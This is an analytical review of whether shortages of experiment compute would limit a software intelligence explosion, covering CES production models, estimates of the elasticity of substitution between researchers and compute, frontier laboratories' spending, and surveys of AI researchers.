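In the CES function, however, cutting labour can slow progress a lot even if adding labour speeds it up only a little. With equal weights and σ = 0.71, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress about four times slower, while raising it tenfold makes progress only 2.45 times faster. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the cut makes progress ten times slower and the increase has no effect. Someone who believes in compute bottlenecks can therefore agree that the slow company would do badly.

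The example is a stronger objection to the assumption of equal weights. In a hypothetical world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks slowly, an economist could set α to 0.5 and σ to 0.71 and conclude that even unlimited labour would speed up progress by no more than 5.7 times. That would be absurd, since today's laboratories must progress far faster than one slow person could. The economist's mistake is setting α to 0.5, when it would be close to zero in that world because the lone researcher could not use more chips.

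The ceiling of 5.7 depends on the claim that the two inputs matter about equally today. Defenders of this claim point out that top researchers earn high salaries and that researchers ask for more compute, which suggests that both are scarce. They say the slow company's staff would not ask for more compute, because they would have no time to prepare experiments for the chips they already had. So laboratories may have moved from one regime towards the other as they grew, whether or not this was a coincidence.

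This reply also has a weakness, since the slow company could probably put more compute to use. It could let a program search through thousands of designs, or run every test at full size to avoid the work of extrapolating from smaller ones. Evolution produced the human brain without thought, through an enormous number of trials. If brute force can replace thought this widely, σ is higher than the bottleneck argument requires, at least when labour is the scarce input.

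The formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, but their roles in research may differ. More compute might always help, while labour multiplies the result by at most a fixed factor, say ten, because at some point nobody can design the experiments any better. This would limit what labour can add without implying that compute should already have stopped mattering. It would also mean that if a company kept increasing both inputs together, extra labour would eventually add nothing, which is odd but not impossible.

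Intuitions about such companies may also mislead because current research methods suit the current mix of people and chips. A company suddenly put in SlowCorp's position could not complete a normal training run in its one week. An industry that had always worked under those limits would have automated its routine tests and learned to train models on far more chips at once. It would still be slower than today's industry, but probably by less than the sudden change suggests. Similarly, a laboratory that suddenly gained a million AI researchers might get little from them until it reorganised.

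### Ideas get harder to find

The CES function covers one moment. Over months or years, researchers use up the easiest improvements, and the improvements they find change the supply of AI labour. Models of this process usually start from an equation that Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI methods, and Ȧ is the speed at which it rises. L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or hinder one another. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β is above zero when ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A then divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.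 Economists call this the fishing-out effect because the easier ideas are found first.

In most industries, companies have to keep hiring to sustain the same growth. AI research could differ once AI systems do all the labour, because a method that halves the compute each system needs lets the same chips run twice as many systems. Each doubling of A then doubles L, and progress accelerates if the return to research effort, r = λ/β, is above 1.

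At r = 1.2, for example, a company needs about 78 per cent more research effort after each doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. An all-AI workforce on fixed chips gives it 100 per cent more, so growth speeds up. At r = 0.83, the company would need about 130 per cent more, so growth would slow.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else ran short, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Ho and Whitfill warn, however, that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise found that AI software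 has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. That report assumed σ = 1, a value that Davidson, one of its authors, later said was probably a bit too high.

Whitfill and Wu join the two parts of the theory by replacing L with the CES function, so that progress depends on compute as well as labour. They then consider what would happen if AI did the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress still accelerates without limit whenever λ is larger than β. If σ equals 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so the same acceleration requires (1 − α)λ to be larger than β. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates.

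If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches its ceiling, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. Progress could accelerate forever only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 still allows a burst of rapid progress before research effort reaches the ceiling, and the burst could be large if the ceiling is 32 or 100 times today's pace.

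All three conditions treat the supply of experiments as fixed. Davidson objects that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a doubling of efficiency could double both labour and experiments. Because the CES function doubles when both inputs double, research effort would keep up with efficiency at any value of σ, and acceleration would again require only that λ be larger than β. But if experiments have to stay near frontier size, better methods don't increase their supply, because they make the laboratory's experiments and its final run more efficient by the same factor and leave K/T unchanged. Much of the disagreement about σ is therefore about how large an experiment has to be to be informative.

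### What the models of 2026 add

Several models from 2026 treat a shortage of experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues add scarce data, tasks AI cannot yet do, and slow processes. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They think software alone could not set off an explosion if experiments need proportionately more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they don't know whether experiments do.

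Cunningham and colleagues don't choose a value of σ, because they doubt anyone understands well enough how humans, AI systems and experiments combine. Instead, they estimate how strongly one improvement in AI leads to the next. They measure AI ability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since early 2025, based on Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI raises their own productivity, estimates they consider too high. Acceleration was therefore not yet sustaining itself, though they think the gain per point is rising. If compute for experiments became the bottleneck, the gain would fall again and the acceleration would be temporary.

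Their appendix also considers a shortage of training compute. Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so in an extreme case, a better method might not help until a company has enough training compute to exploit it. AI researchers could then discover excellent methods on today's chips and still have to wait for new chips before the methods became useful. This shortage could arise even if the experiments themselves needed little compute.

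*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research labour as many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can. It treats the tasks as complements, with a σ of 0.61. This σ describes how well one task can substitute for another, not how well labour can replace experiments. The tasks that only humans can do limit how much AI can raise output. If AI can do half of all the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to about six times what the human staff would produce alone. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is more than 350 times.

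Lasting acceleration in this model has two requirements. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the compute needed to run it has to fall quickly enough, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to spread its labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must be above 1, and gets baseline values of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for reducing the compute AI labour needs. The second value is so close to the threshold that modest errors in the data decide whether the requirement is met. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, both requirements held in 49 per cent. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so a laboratory could meet both requirements and still run out of chips for its tests.

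Ord focuses on the time between one generation of AI and the next, which more researchers or chips can't always shorten. In many models with r above 1, AI ability becomes infinite on a particular date. Nobody expects this literally, but such a model may describe a period of extreme growth well. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the time between generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every generation took three months, there would be only four in a year, and ability would stay finite however large each jump was. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

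Chan and colleagues say that frontier training runs can take three months or more, and suggest that companies might shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Experiments also take time to run, and most of the researchers Forethought asked about a 900-fold increase in labour named this as the main limit.

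## What laboratories spend on researchers and on computing

Nobody can observe a laboratory's output elasticities directly, but its budget is indirect evidence of them. If an extra dollar spent on hiring speeds up research more than an extra dollar spent on chips, a company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending from chips to hiring until an extra dollar spent on either has the same effect.

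Suppose the company has L employees at a cost of w each, and K units of compute at a price of r each. One per cent more labour costs one per cent of wL and raises the pace of progress by ε_L per cent, where ε_L is the output elasticity of labour. The gain per dollar is therefore proportional to ε_L/wL, and the gain from compute to ε_K/rK. When the two are equal,

ε_L / ε_K = wL / rK.

If a cost-minimising company spends four times as much on experiment compute as on researchers, the elasticity of compute must be four times that of labour, and the company is in the compute-dominated regime. This follows only if the company can freely change its mix of the two, pays one market price for each however much it buys, and spends the money on research. Frontier laboratories do not fully meet any of these conditions.

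### Staff and compute in the accounts

The most recent detailed figures come from the document Anthropic amended in November 2026 before its planned sale of shares. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that staff cost the company $1.7 billion from July to September, or about $107,000 per employee per month, implying about 5,300 employees. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the same quarter, nearly six times as much, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research company Sacra. Compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier.

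Both figures cover more than research. The pay figure includes people who sell and support the product, and the compute figure includes the chips that serve customers. The quarter's accounts also contain a $2 billion charge for Anthropic's matching of employees' donations to charity. The pay figure must exclude this charge, which is larger than the whole figure. Counting it as a staff benefit would more than double the cost of labour.

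The figures for OpenAI are older but more informative about research. Press reports put its salaries at $700 million in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that its research and development compute that year, excluding final training runs, cost about $4.5 billion. The press reports give only $1 billion for what OpenAI itself classed as research compute, probably because the company counted many experiments and unreleased models as "training". The salary figure excludes shares, which are a large part of pay at these companies. If salary is 40 per cent of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their study of laboratories' spending, OpenAI's staff cost about $1.75 billion.

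The table shows how much the result depends on what one counts. The fractions in the third and fourth rows are assumptions for illustration, because Anthropic does not publish the split.

| What is counted | Staff | Compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026: all pay, all compute | $1.7bn | $9.9bn | 85% |
| Anthropic: all pay plus matched donations, all compute | $3.7bn | $9.9bn | 73% |
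| Anthropic: all pay, one third of compute | $1.7bn | $3.3bn | 66% |
| Anthropic: half of pay, two thirds of compute | $0.85bn | $6.6bn | 89% |
| OpenAI, 2024: salaries, research and development compute without final runs | $0.7bn | $4.5bn | 87% |
| OpenAI: salaries, compute classed as research | $0.7bn | $1bn | 59% |
| OpenAI: estimated total pay, compute classed as research | $1.75bn | $1bn | 36% |

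Compute accounts for most of the spending in every row except the last. That row probably understates experiment compute, because Epoch AI could trace only a small part of OpenAI's spending to final training runs. Taken at face value, the budgets suggest a compute-dominated regime at both companies.

OpenAI's compute spending has kept growing. Using the company's projections, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that research and development took roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year, a smaller share than in 2024. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion,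 close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

Smaller companies spend far less. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million, respectively, on research and development compute over about a year.

### Contracts, prices and the supply of people

A laboratory cannot quickly reverse a decision to buy chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in seven of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts and finds that the company cannot cancel 70 per cent of that amount, even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing, a week later, put all the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If Anthropic's managers decided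 tomorrow that people were worth more than chips, their spending on chips might not fall for years. This year's budget therefore partly reflects what they expected when they signed the contracts.

Laboratories could still hire more people without giving up any chips. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so a lack of money probably doesn't limit its hiring. It may be unable to find enough suitable people, or its teams may be unable to absorb newcomers any faster. In either case, another good researcher would be worth more to the company than their salary, so labour's share of the budget understates the elasticity of research output with respect to labour.

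The price of compute raises a similar problem. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which according to the filing "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. The company therefore pays at least two prices for much the same thing, and the inference requires the price of the last unit it buys. If short-term compute costs twice as much, the $5 billion bought only as much as $2.5 billion would have bought under multi-year contracts, and the quarter's whole supply would have cost about $14.7 billion at the short-term price. Using that figure raises compute's share from 85 to 90 per cent.

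The shortage of people makes labour's elasticity look too small, and the expensive extra chips do the same for compute's. Public data don't show which error is larger.

Some laboratories, including Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, get their chips from parent companies instead of renting them on the market. These parent companies also use chips for other products, and Google rents them to customers. Outsiders do not know how Google divides its supply, so Epoch AI could only estimate that DeepMind used the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If a parent company rations chips between its divisions, its researchers may badly want more compute without this appearing as a higher price. Nvidia's power to charge high prices, by contrast, does not by itself invalidate the inference, because a laboratory that rents Nvidia's chips still compares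 what it pays for them with what it pays for staff.

One critic of this kind of estimate, trying to work out how misleading the budgets might be, guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. These guesses imply elasticities of about 0.58 for labour and 0.24 for compute, so a cost-minimising company would spend nearly two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic believed that Anthropic spent only about 0.28 times as much, roughly a ninth of that ratio. The elasticities are guesses and the budget ratio is rough, but anyone who agrees that researchers matter more at the margin has to explain why laboratories spend so much more on chips. The most likely explanation is a shortage of people worth hiring.

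### What very high pay is evidence of

Pay for leading researchers has risen far above what most companies pay anyone. Kabir reports that competition has pushed the yearly pay of AI specialists at companies such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI into seven figures. In 2025, Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and that person left after a year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

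The $1 billion that Meta offered one person could have paid about 2,900 junior researchers at American rates for a year. If Meta had mainly needed more people to write code and run tests, hiring them would have been a better use of the money. The offer makes more sense if that person had something that a large number of ordinary recruits could not supply, probably research taste.

Taste is also worth more to a laboratory with more compute. Suppose a research leader directs $5 billion of experiment compute a year and, by choosing better experiments, raises the share that succeed from 5 to 5.5 per cent. The laboratory gets ten per cent more successes from the same chips. Achieving the same gain with more compute would cost $500 million, assuming the laboratory had enough ideas to test, so it could sensibly pay the leader a very large sum. One more competent programmer would not improve every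 experiment. Pay for research leaders can therefore rise with the compute budget even when hiring more people would add almost nothing.

Laboratories have other reasons to pay a famous researcher. A recruit from a rival may know which of the rival's methods worked, saving the new employer many experiments, and may persuade colleagues to follow. The reported value of a pay package can also exceed what the company ends up paying, because full payment usually depends on the recruit staying for several years.

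Anthropic's average pay is $107,000 a month, or about $1.3 million a year. Kabir takes this as a sign that the spending on talent goes well beyond a few famous recruits, which would be evidence of a broader shortage of skilled people. But the average includes staff outside research and doesn't show how pay varies between employees, so it can't show what an ordinary extra researcher is worth.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ

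A single year's budget can help estimate only the output elasticities. To estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, economists need to see how a company changes its mix of researchers and computing when prices change. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the first attempt to do this for frontier laboratories. Whitfill and Wu collected yearly data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Their main estimates use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25.

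The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. The pay figures come from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, with gaps filled from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is based on the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the number of operations those chips perform in an hour.

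Whitfill and Wu describe their estimate of research compute as the coarsest of their measures. They added up the training compute of each company's notable models for each year and divided the total by three, because a press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They used this ratio for every company and year.

Their baseline model assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. With the CES function, this gives

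ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + c,

where K/L is research compute per employee, w/r is the cost of an employee relative to the price of compute, and c is a constant for each company. The constants remove lasting differences between companies, so the estimate depends on how each company changed over time.

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data. With the larger figure, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9.

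Their alternative model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to K/T, where T is the company's training compute. The equation becomes

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + c.

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when errors in the data are included. Economic theory rules out a negative σ, so Whitfill and Wu treat the result as zero, which means that labour and computing are used in fixed proportions. However, the interval based on the larger standard error extends to about 0.7, the value for American manufacturing, and at that value extra labour still helps.

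### How a change of unit reverses the answer

A hypothetical company shows why the two results differ so much. Over several years, the price of a computing operation falls tenfold, wages stay the same, and the company's largest training run grows a hundredfold. The company responds by giving each employee a hundred times as much research compute.

In the baseline model, the company buys computing operations, which have become ten times cheaper relative to staff, and it now uses a hundred times as many per employee. A hundred is ten squared, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2. The company spends ten times as much on compute per employee as before, even though compute is cheaper, which suggests that it has been substituting compute for staff.

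In the alternative model, the company buys experiments. A full-size experiment now needs a hundred times as many operations, each at a tenth of the old price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs exactly as many experiments per employee as before, so σ is zero. In this model, its higher spending suggests that its staff cannot do without experiments.

Both accounts describe the same spending but use different prices. The price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. The same increase in spending therefore implies that researchers and compute are substitutes when measured against the price of compute, and complements when measured against the price of an experiment. Actual laboratories followed a similar pattern.

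Whether we measure compute directly or by the number of experiments it can run affects the forecast for a large increase in labour, but it matters much less for identifying today's regime. For a given size of frontier model, one per cent more compute allows one per cent more experiments, and spending is the same under both measures. Compute's share of the budget therefore gives the same estimate of output elasticity.

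Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to prefer the alternative model. If the baseline were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. They also say the baseline has better data, and they leave open which model is correct.

Their measure of research compute weakens this reason considerably. They set research compute to a third of training compute everywhere, so K/T and the number of near-frontier experiments never change. Adding training compute to the equation therefore adds three times research compute, the quantity the equation is supposed to explain. Once the equation controls for that, only headcount is left to explain. The alternative estimate of σ thus comes entirely from how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and would probably have differed from the baseline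 estimate whichever model was true. The equation explains 98 per cent of the variation in the data, but such a close fit was almost guaranteed with training compute on both sides. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the alternative estimate could be badly wrong because they have in effect assumed a constant number of experiments.

### Objections to the data

The ratio of one to three also looks wrong. The spending shares that Denain and Wu published after the study of σ imply that companies spend roughly three to nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. Another critic calculated that the study's method would put the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024.

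Even an error this large doesn't change σ if the true figure is always 30 times the estimate, because the constant c absorbs the difference. But the estimate of σ will be wrong if that ratio has changed as chips became cheaper, for example because laboratories now do more experiments for each final run than they did in 2016. Nobody has published figures for enough years to check this.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different samples and measures. The numbers in brackets are standard errors. In every row except the last, they allow for errors in the data.

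| Version of the analysis | σ, counting compute | σ, counting experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

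They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the baseline estimate is less robust than that suggests. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1 between complements and substitutes. In the data from 2020 onwards, which best reflect today's laboratories, the estimate is above 1 but too uncertain to rule out complements. The results for experiments vary less, though they all use the same fixed ratio of research to training compute.

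The last row addresses a different problem. If researchers became better at using chips, a laboratory might both pay them more and give them more compute, so wages and compute would rise together even if neither caused the other. Whitfill and Wu therefore used general wages for skilled workers in each company's area to isolate changes in pay unrelated to AI research. The estimates barely changed. This correction does not improve the measurement of research compute, and it assumes that local wages affect a laboratory's mix of inputs only through what it pays its staff.

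A reader of an early version also pointed out that better methods had made the effective price of compute fall faster than chip rents. The same purchases would then imply a lower σ in the baseline model, and Whitfill and Wu agreed that their estimate had missed this. Another reader suggested that bulk discounts and the difficulty of growing quickly had distorted the companies' choices, and that these distortions had changed over the decade. Whitfill and Wu accepted that this could also bias the result, and hope to measure σ more directly with randomised trials.

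The study also treats all employees as alike. A laboratory can hire more people, but it cannot hire people who think 30 times faster, and it can hire very few who are much better than its best researchers. Even perfectly accurate data on past spending would therefore contain almost no information about how well faster or more capable researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

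## What researchers say slows them down

Several groups have asked AI researchers whether their laboratories mainly need chips or cannot find enough people to hire. Researchers can often tell, at least in their own work, which makes their answers useful where spending data cannot show the difference.

### A working day in each regime

In a strongly compute-dominated laboratory, a researcher might start the day with three experiments written and none running, because other teams' jobs are ahead in the queue. The list of untested ideas grows every week. The team spends much of its time deciding which tests to drop or shrink, and a new colleague would mostly add to the queue. In a strongly talent-dominated laboratory, a researcher could start a run within minutes but has no experiment ready. The code for the next one is half written, nobody has studied last week's results, and some chips are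 idle or repeating tests of little value.

Most real laboratories would show a mixture. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, describes a typical month at a frontier company. Most of the company's compute goes to one big training run, and the teams share the rest. Each team trains a small model about once a week, after even smaller runs to find bugs. While one team writes code or studies its results, another uses the chips. The chips can therefore be busy all month even if every researcher spends most of that time writing code.

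A long list of untested ideas is just as ambiguous as evidence, because a laboratory can have a hundred poor ideas without being short of compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, said that many researchers have long lists of things to try. He said the hard parts were choosing among them on incomplete evidence and working out why a promising idea had failed.

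A better sign is how much faster a team works when it suddenly gets more chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if a company's best team got all of the company's compute instead of a fifth, it would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. That implies an elasticity of about 0.25 for compute. If AI did the coding almost instantly, they guess, the same increase in compute would make the team about five times as fast, which implies an elasticity of 1. Faster coding alone could make a laboratory compute-dominated.

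Douglas guessed that ten times more compute would make the whole Gemini programme perhaps five times faster, and thought that compute and research taste limited it more than engineering did. Trenton Bricken, who worked on Anthropic's interpretability team (which studies what happens inside a model), agreed about Gemini but said that a shortage of talented engineers was a big bottleneck for the team.

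Accounts from 2025 and 2026 also mention scarce chips. In a 2026 interview, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had many long-term projects queued up and that its staff did most of their coding with Codex, its AI coding tool (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). OpenAI reserves a large part of its compute for the methods it expects to matter most as models grow, although it could always use those chips to "slightly accelerate many smaller things". The word "slightly" matters because a queue shows that extra compute would be useful but not how useful.

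In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that compute is scarce at all the top laboratories and that they spend most of it on fairly predictable improvements to the next model. Lambert also thinks that research depends heavily on studying data, building intuition and sometimes launching a big run on a hunch. A laboratory can be short of both compute and talent, since having fewer chips gives it more reason to want people with good hunches.

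### The Georgetown survey

In mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what limited their work. It published the results in a 2023 report and a 2024 conference paper. The project's public archive, *Compute Survey 2022*, lists both as results of the same survey, so they count as one piece of evidence.

According to the conference paper *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), the survey team collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in industry found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, from fewer than 2 per cent of the people on its lists. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government.

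The survey covered each researcher's most significant recent project and their most compute-intensive one. For the most significant project, 90 per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, against 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. The researchers also chose what they would spend the extra money on first if their current project's budget doubled. About 52 per cent chose hiring researchers, programmers or engineers, roughly a fifth chose compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data.

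Gelles and colleagues then asked how often, over the past two years, a shortage had made people reject, revise or abandon a project. Researchers rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Lack of data was also the most common reason for revising projects, but lack of compute and lack of researchers did not differ significantly as reasons for revision. Some 76 per cent had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they had too little compute, while 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason. Compute shortages seem to have made people shrink their experiments more often than give them up.

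These answers don't directly show which regime applies, because a project can depend entirely on its staff's skill and still gain little from one more person. The question about a doubled budget comes closer, but the answers to it also depend on what people and computing cost, and academics reported paying less for compute than industry researchers did.

The sample is also weak evidence about frontier laboratories. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggested that academics without much compute had already moved to subjects that don't need it. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a person can truthfully report no shortage of compute because they chose their subject to avoid one.

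Industry staff are not necessarily closer to the frontier. Many companies that employ AI engineers don't train leading models, and 84 of the 120 industry respondents worked at companies with more than 500 employees, which could include banks as well as companies like Google. The survey's highest option for a project's computing use was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours" (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains most AI models), and so few people chose it that the team merged it with the category below. By Epoch AI's estimates, the final training run of GPT-4.5 took at least 86 million chip-hours, more than 170 times that threshold.

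The respondents who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it. According to CSET, they chose extra compute as their top budget priority more often than other respondents. Gelles and colleagues accept that a lack of compute was holding back work on more general models, but conclude that this affected only a small minority of AI researchers. Frontier researchers belong to that minority, so the survey's average does not represent them well.

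### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who worked much closer to the frontier. In their scenario, a company has 30 copies of each employee working at 30 times the speed. The company's compute keeps growing at its usual pace, and the copies run on extra chips, so they don't take compute away from experiments.

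The interviewers first asked about a real project that had taken at least a month and how long it would have taken in the scenario. They then asked how quickly the company would make several years' worth of normal progress. The table shows those answers converted into speeds.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times |
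| 2 | 2 to 10 times | about 3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the overall range as 2 to 20 times. Most of the five researchers saw run time as the main limit, and one said runs were already waiting at the company, so far more labour would not make an enormous difference. Others expected the copies to get more from each run by avoiding subtle mistakes, choosing better tests and stopping tests early.

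The limit also varied with the kind of work. Researchers said that small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. One person thought that fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, was limited more by talent than by compute.

A precise answer to Forethought's question would still not show which regime we are in today. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the average answer at about 5 times. They double it to 10 for algorithmic progress alone, because they attribute about half of AI progress to larger training runs, which the extra labour would not speed up. In the CES function, a tenfold gain from 900 times the labour fits a compute-dominated laboratory (elasticities of 0.34 for labour and 0.66 for compute, with a σ of 1) and a talent-dominated one (0.6 and 0.4, with a σ of 0.75) about equally well.

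### Turning lost compute into an elasticity

Questions about smaller changes in compute are more informative about the present. For the AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls that asked how fast people's research would go with ten times as much compute or only a tenth. Six AI safety researchers answered on Slack. Their median guess was that they would work 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the median answer for ten times the compute was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast.

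Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that these people's work needed less compute than frontier research does. They therefore guessed that a frontier laboratory would fall to 40 per cent of its pace if it lost nine tenths of its compute. If the pace is proportional to K^ε, where K is compute and ε is its elasticity, then

0.1^ε = 0.4, so ε = ln 0.4 / ln 0.1 ≈ 0.40.

The forecast used the guess to work out what would happen if every researcher became 30 times faster while the number of chips stayed the same. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own thinking time. Progress would be 30 × (1/30)^ε times as fast, which equals 30^(1 − ε). Kokotajlo and Lifland put the result at about 7, and the elasticity of 0.43 comes from working backwards from that figure:

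ε = 1 − ln 7 / ln 30 ≈ 0.43.

The gap between 0.40 and 0.43 comes from an arithmetic error. They calculated that having a thirtieth of the compute would cut the pace to 22 per cent of its original level, but their formula gives 26 per cent, and the speed-up should have been about 7.7 instead of 7. This comparison shows that the error matters far less than the choice of answer.

| Answer | Implied elasticity of compute |
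|---|---|
| Slack poll: ten times the compute, 1.18 times the pace | 0.07 |
| Twitter poll: ten times the compute, 1.2 to 2 times the pace | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Slack poll: a tenth of the compute, 0.6 times the pace | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for frontier staff: a tenth of the compute, 0.4 times the pace | 0.40 |
| The same guess, worked back from a speed-up of 7 | 0.43 |
| Douglas on Gemini: ten times the compute, five times the pace | 0.70 |

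The adjustment for frontier staff nearly doubles the elasticity from the Slack poll, and it is based only on the forecasters' judgement. The individual answers behind the median of 0.6 ranged from 0.2 to 1, which correspond to elasticities of 0.70 and zero. The six people expected to lose more from a cut in compute than they would gain from an increase. Complementary inputs would produce that pattern, but six answers are too few to estimate σ.

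To tell which regime applies, the compute elasticity of 0.43 has to be compared with the elasticity for labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the elasticity for thinking speed as 1 − 0.43, or 0.57, so faster researchers would help more than the same percentage increase in compute. They assume that, once everyone is 30 times faster, having 30 times as many researchers would only triple the pace. That implies an elasticity of about 0.32, so more researchers would help less than the same percentage increase in compute. Their forecast therefore looks talent-dominated if labour grows through faster thinking and compute-dominated if it grows through headcount, although the 0.32 applies to a company that faster thinking has already transformed.

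The calculation also treats thinking faster as equivalent to having fewer chips. But a researcher who loses most of a laboratory's chips can still run a few experiments at normal speed, whereas for one who thinks 30 times faster, every experiment seems to take 30 times as long.

### Waiting for a run to finish

The run time of an experiment is easy to mistake for a shortage of compute, because in both cases the researcher is waiting for a computer. Suppose one round of research takes seven days: two for the researcher to code and study results, one for the job to wait in the queue, and four for it to run. The researcher spends five days waiting, but enough chips to eliminate the queue would save only one of them. An AI system that did the researcher's part instantly would save two days. Even with both improvements, each round would still take four days.

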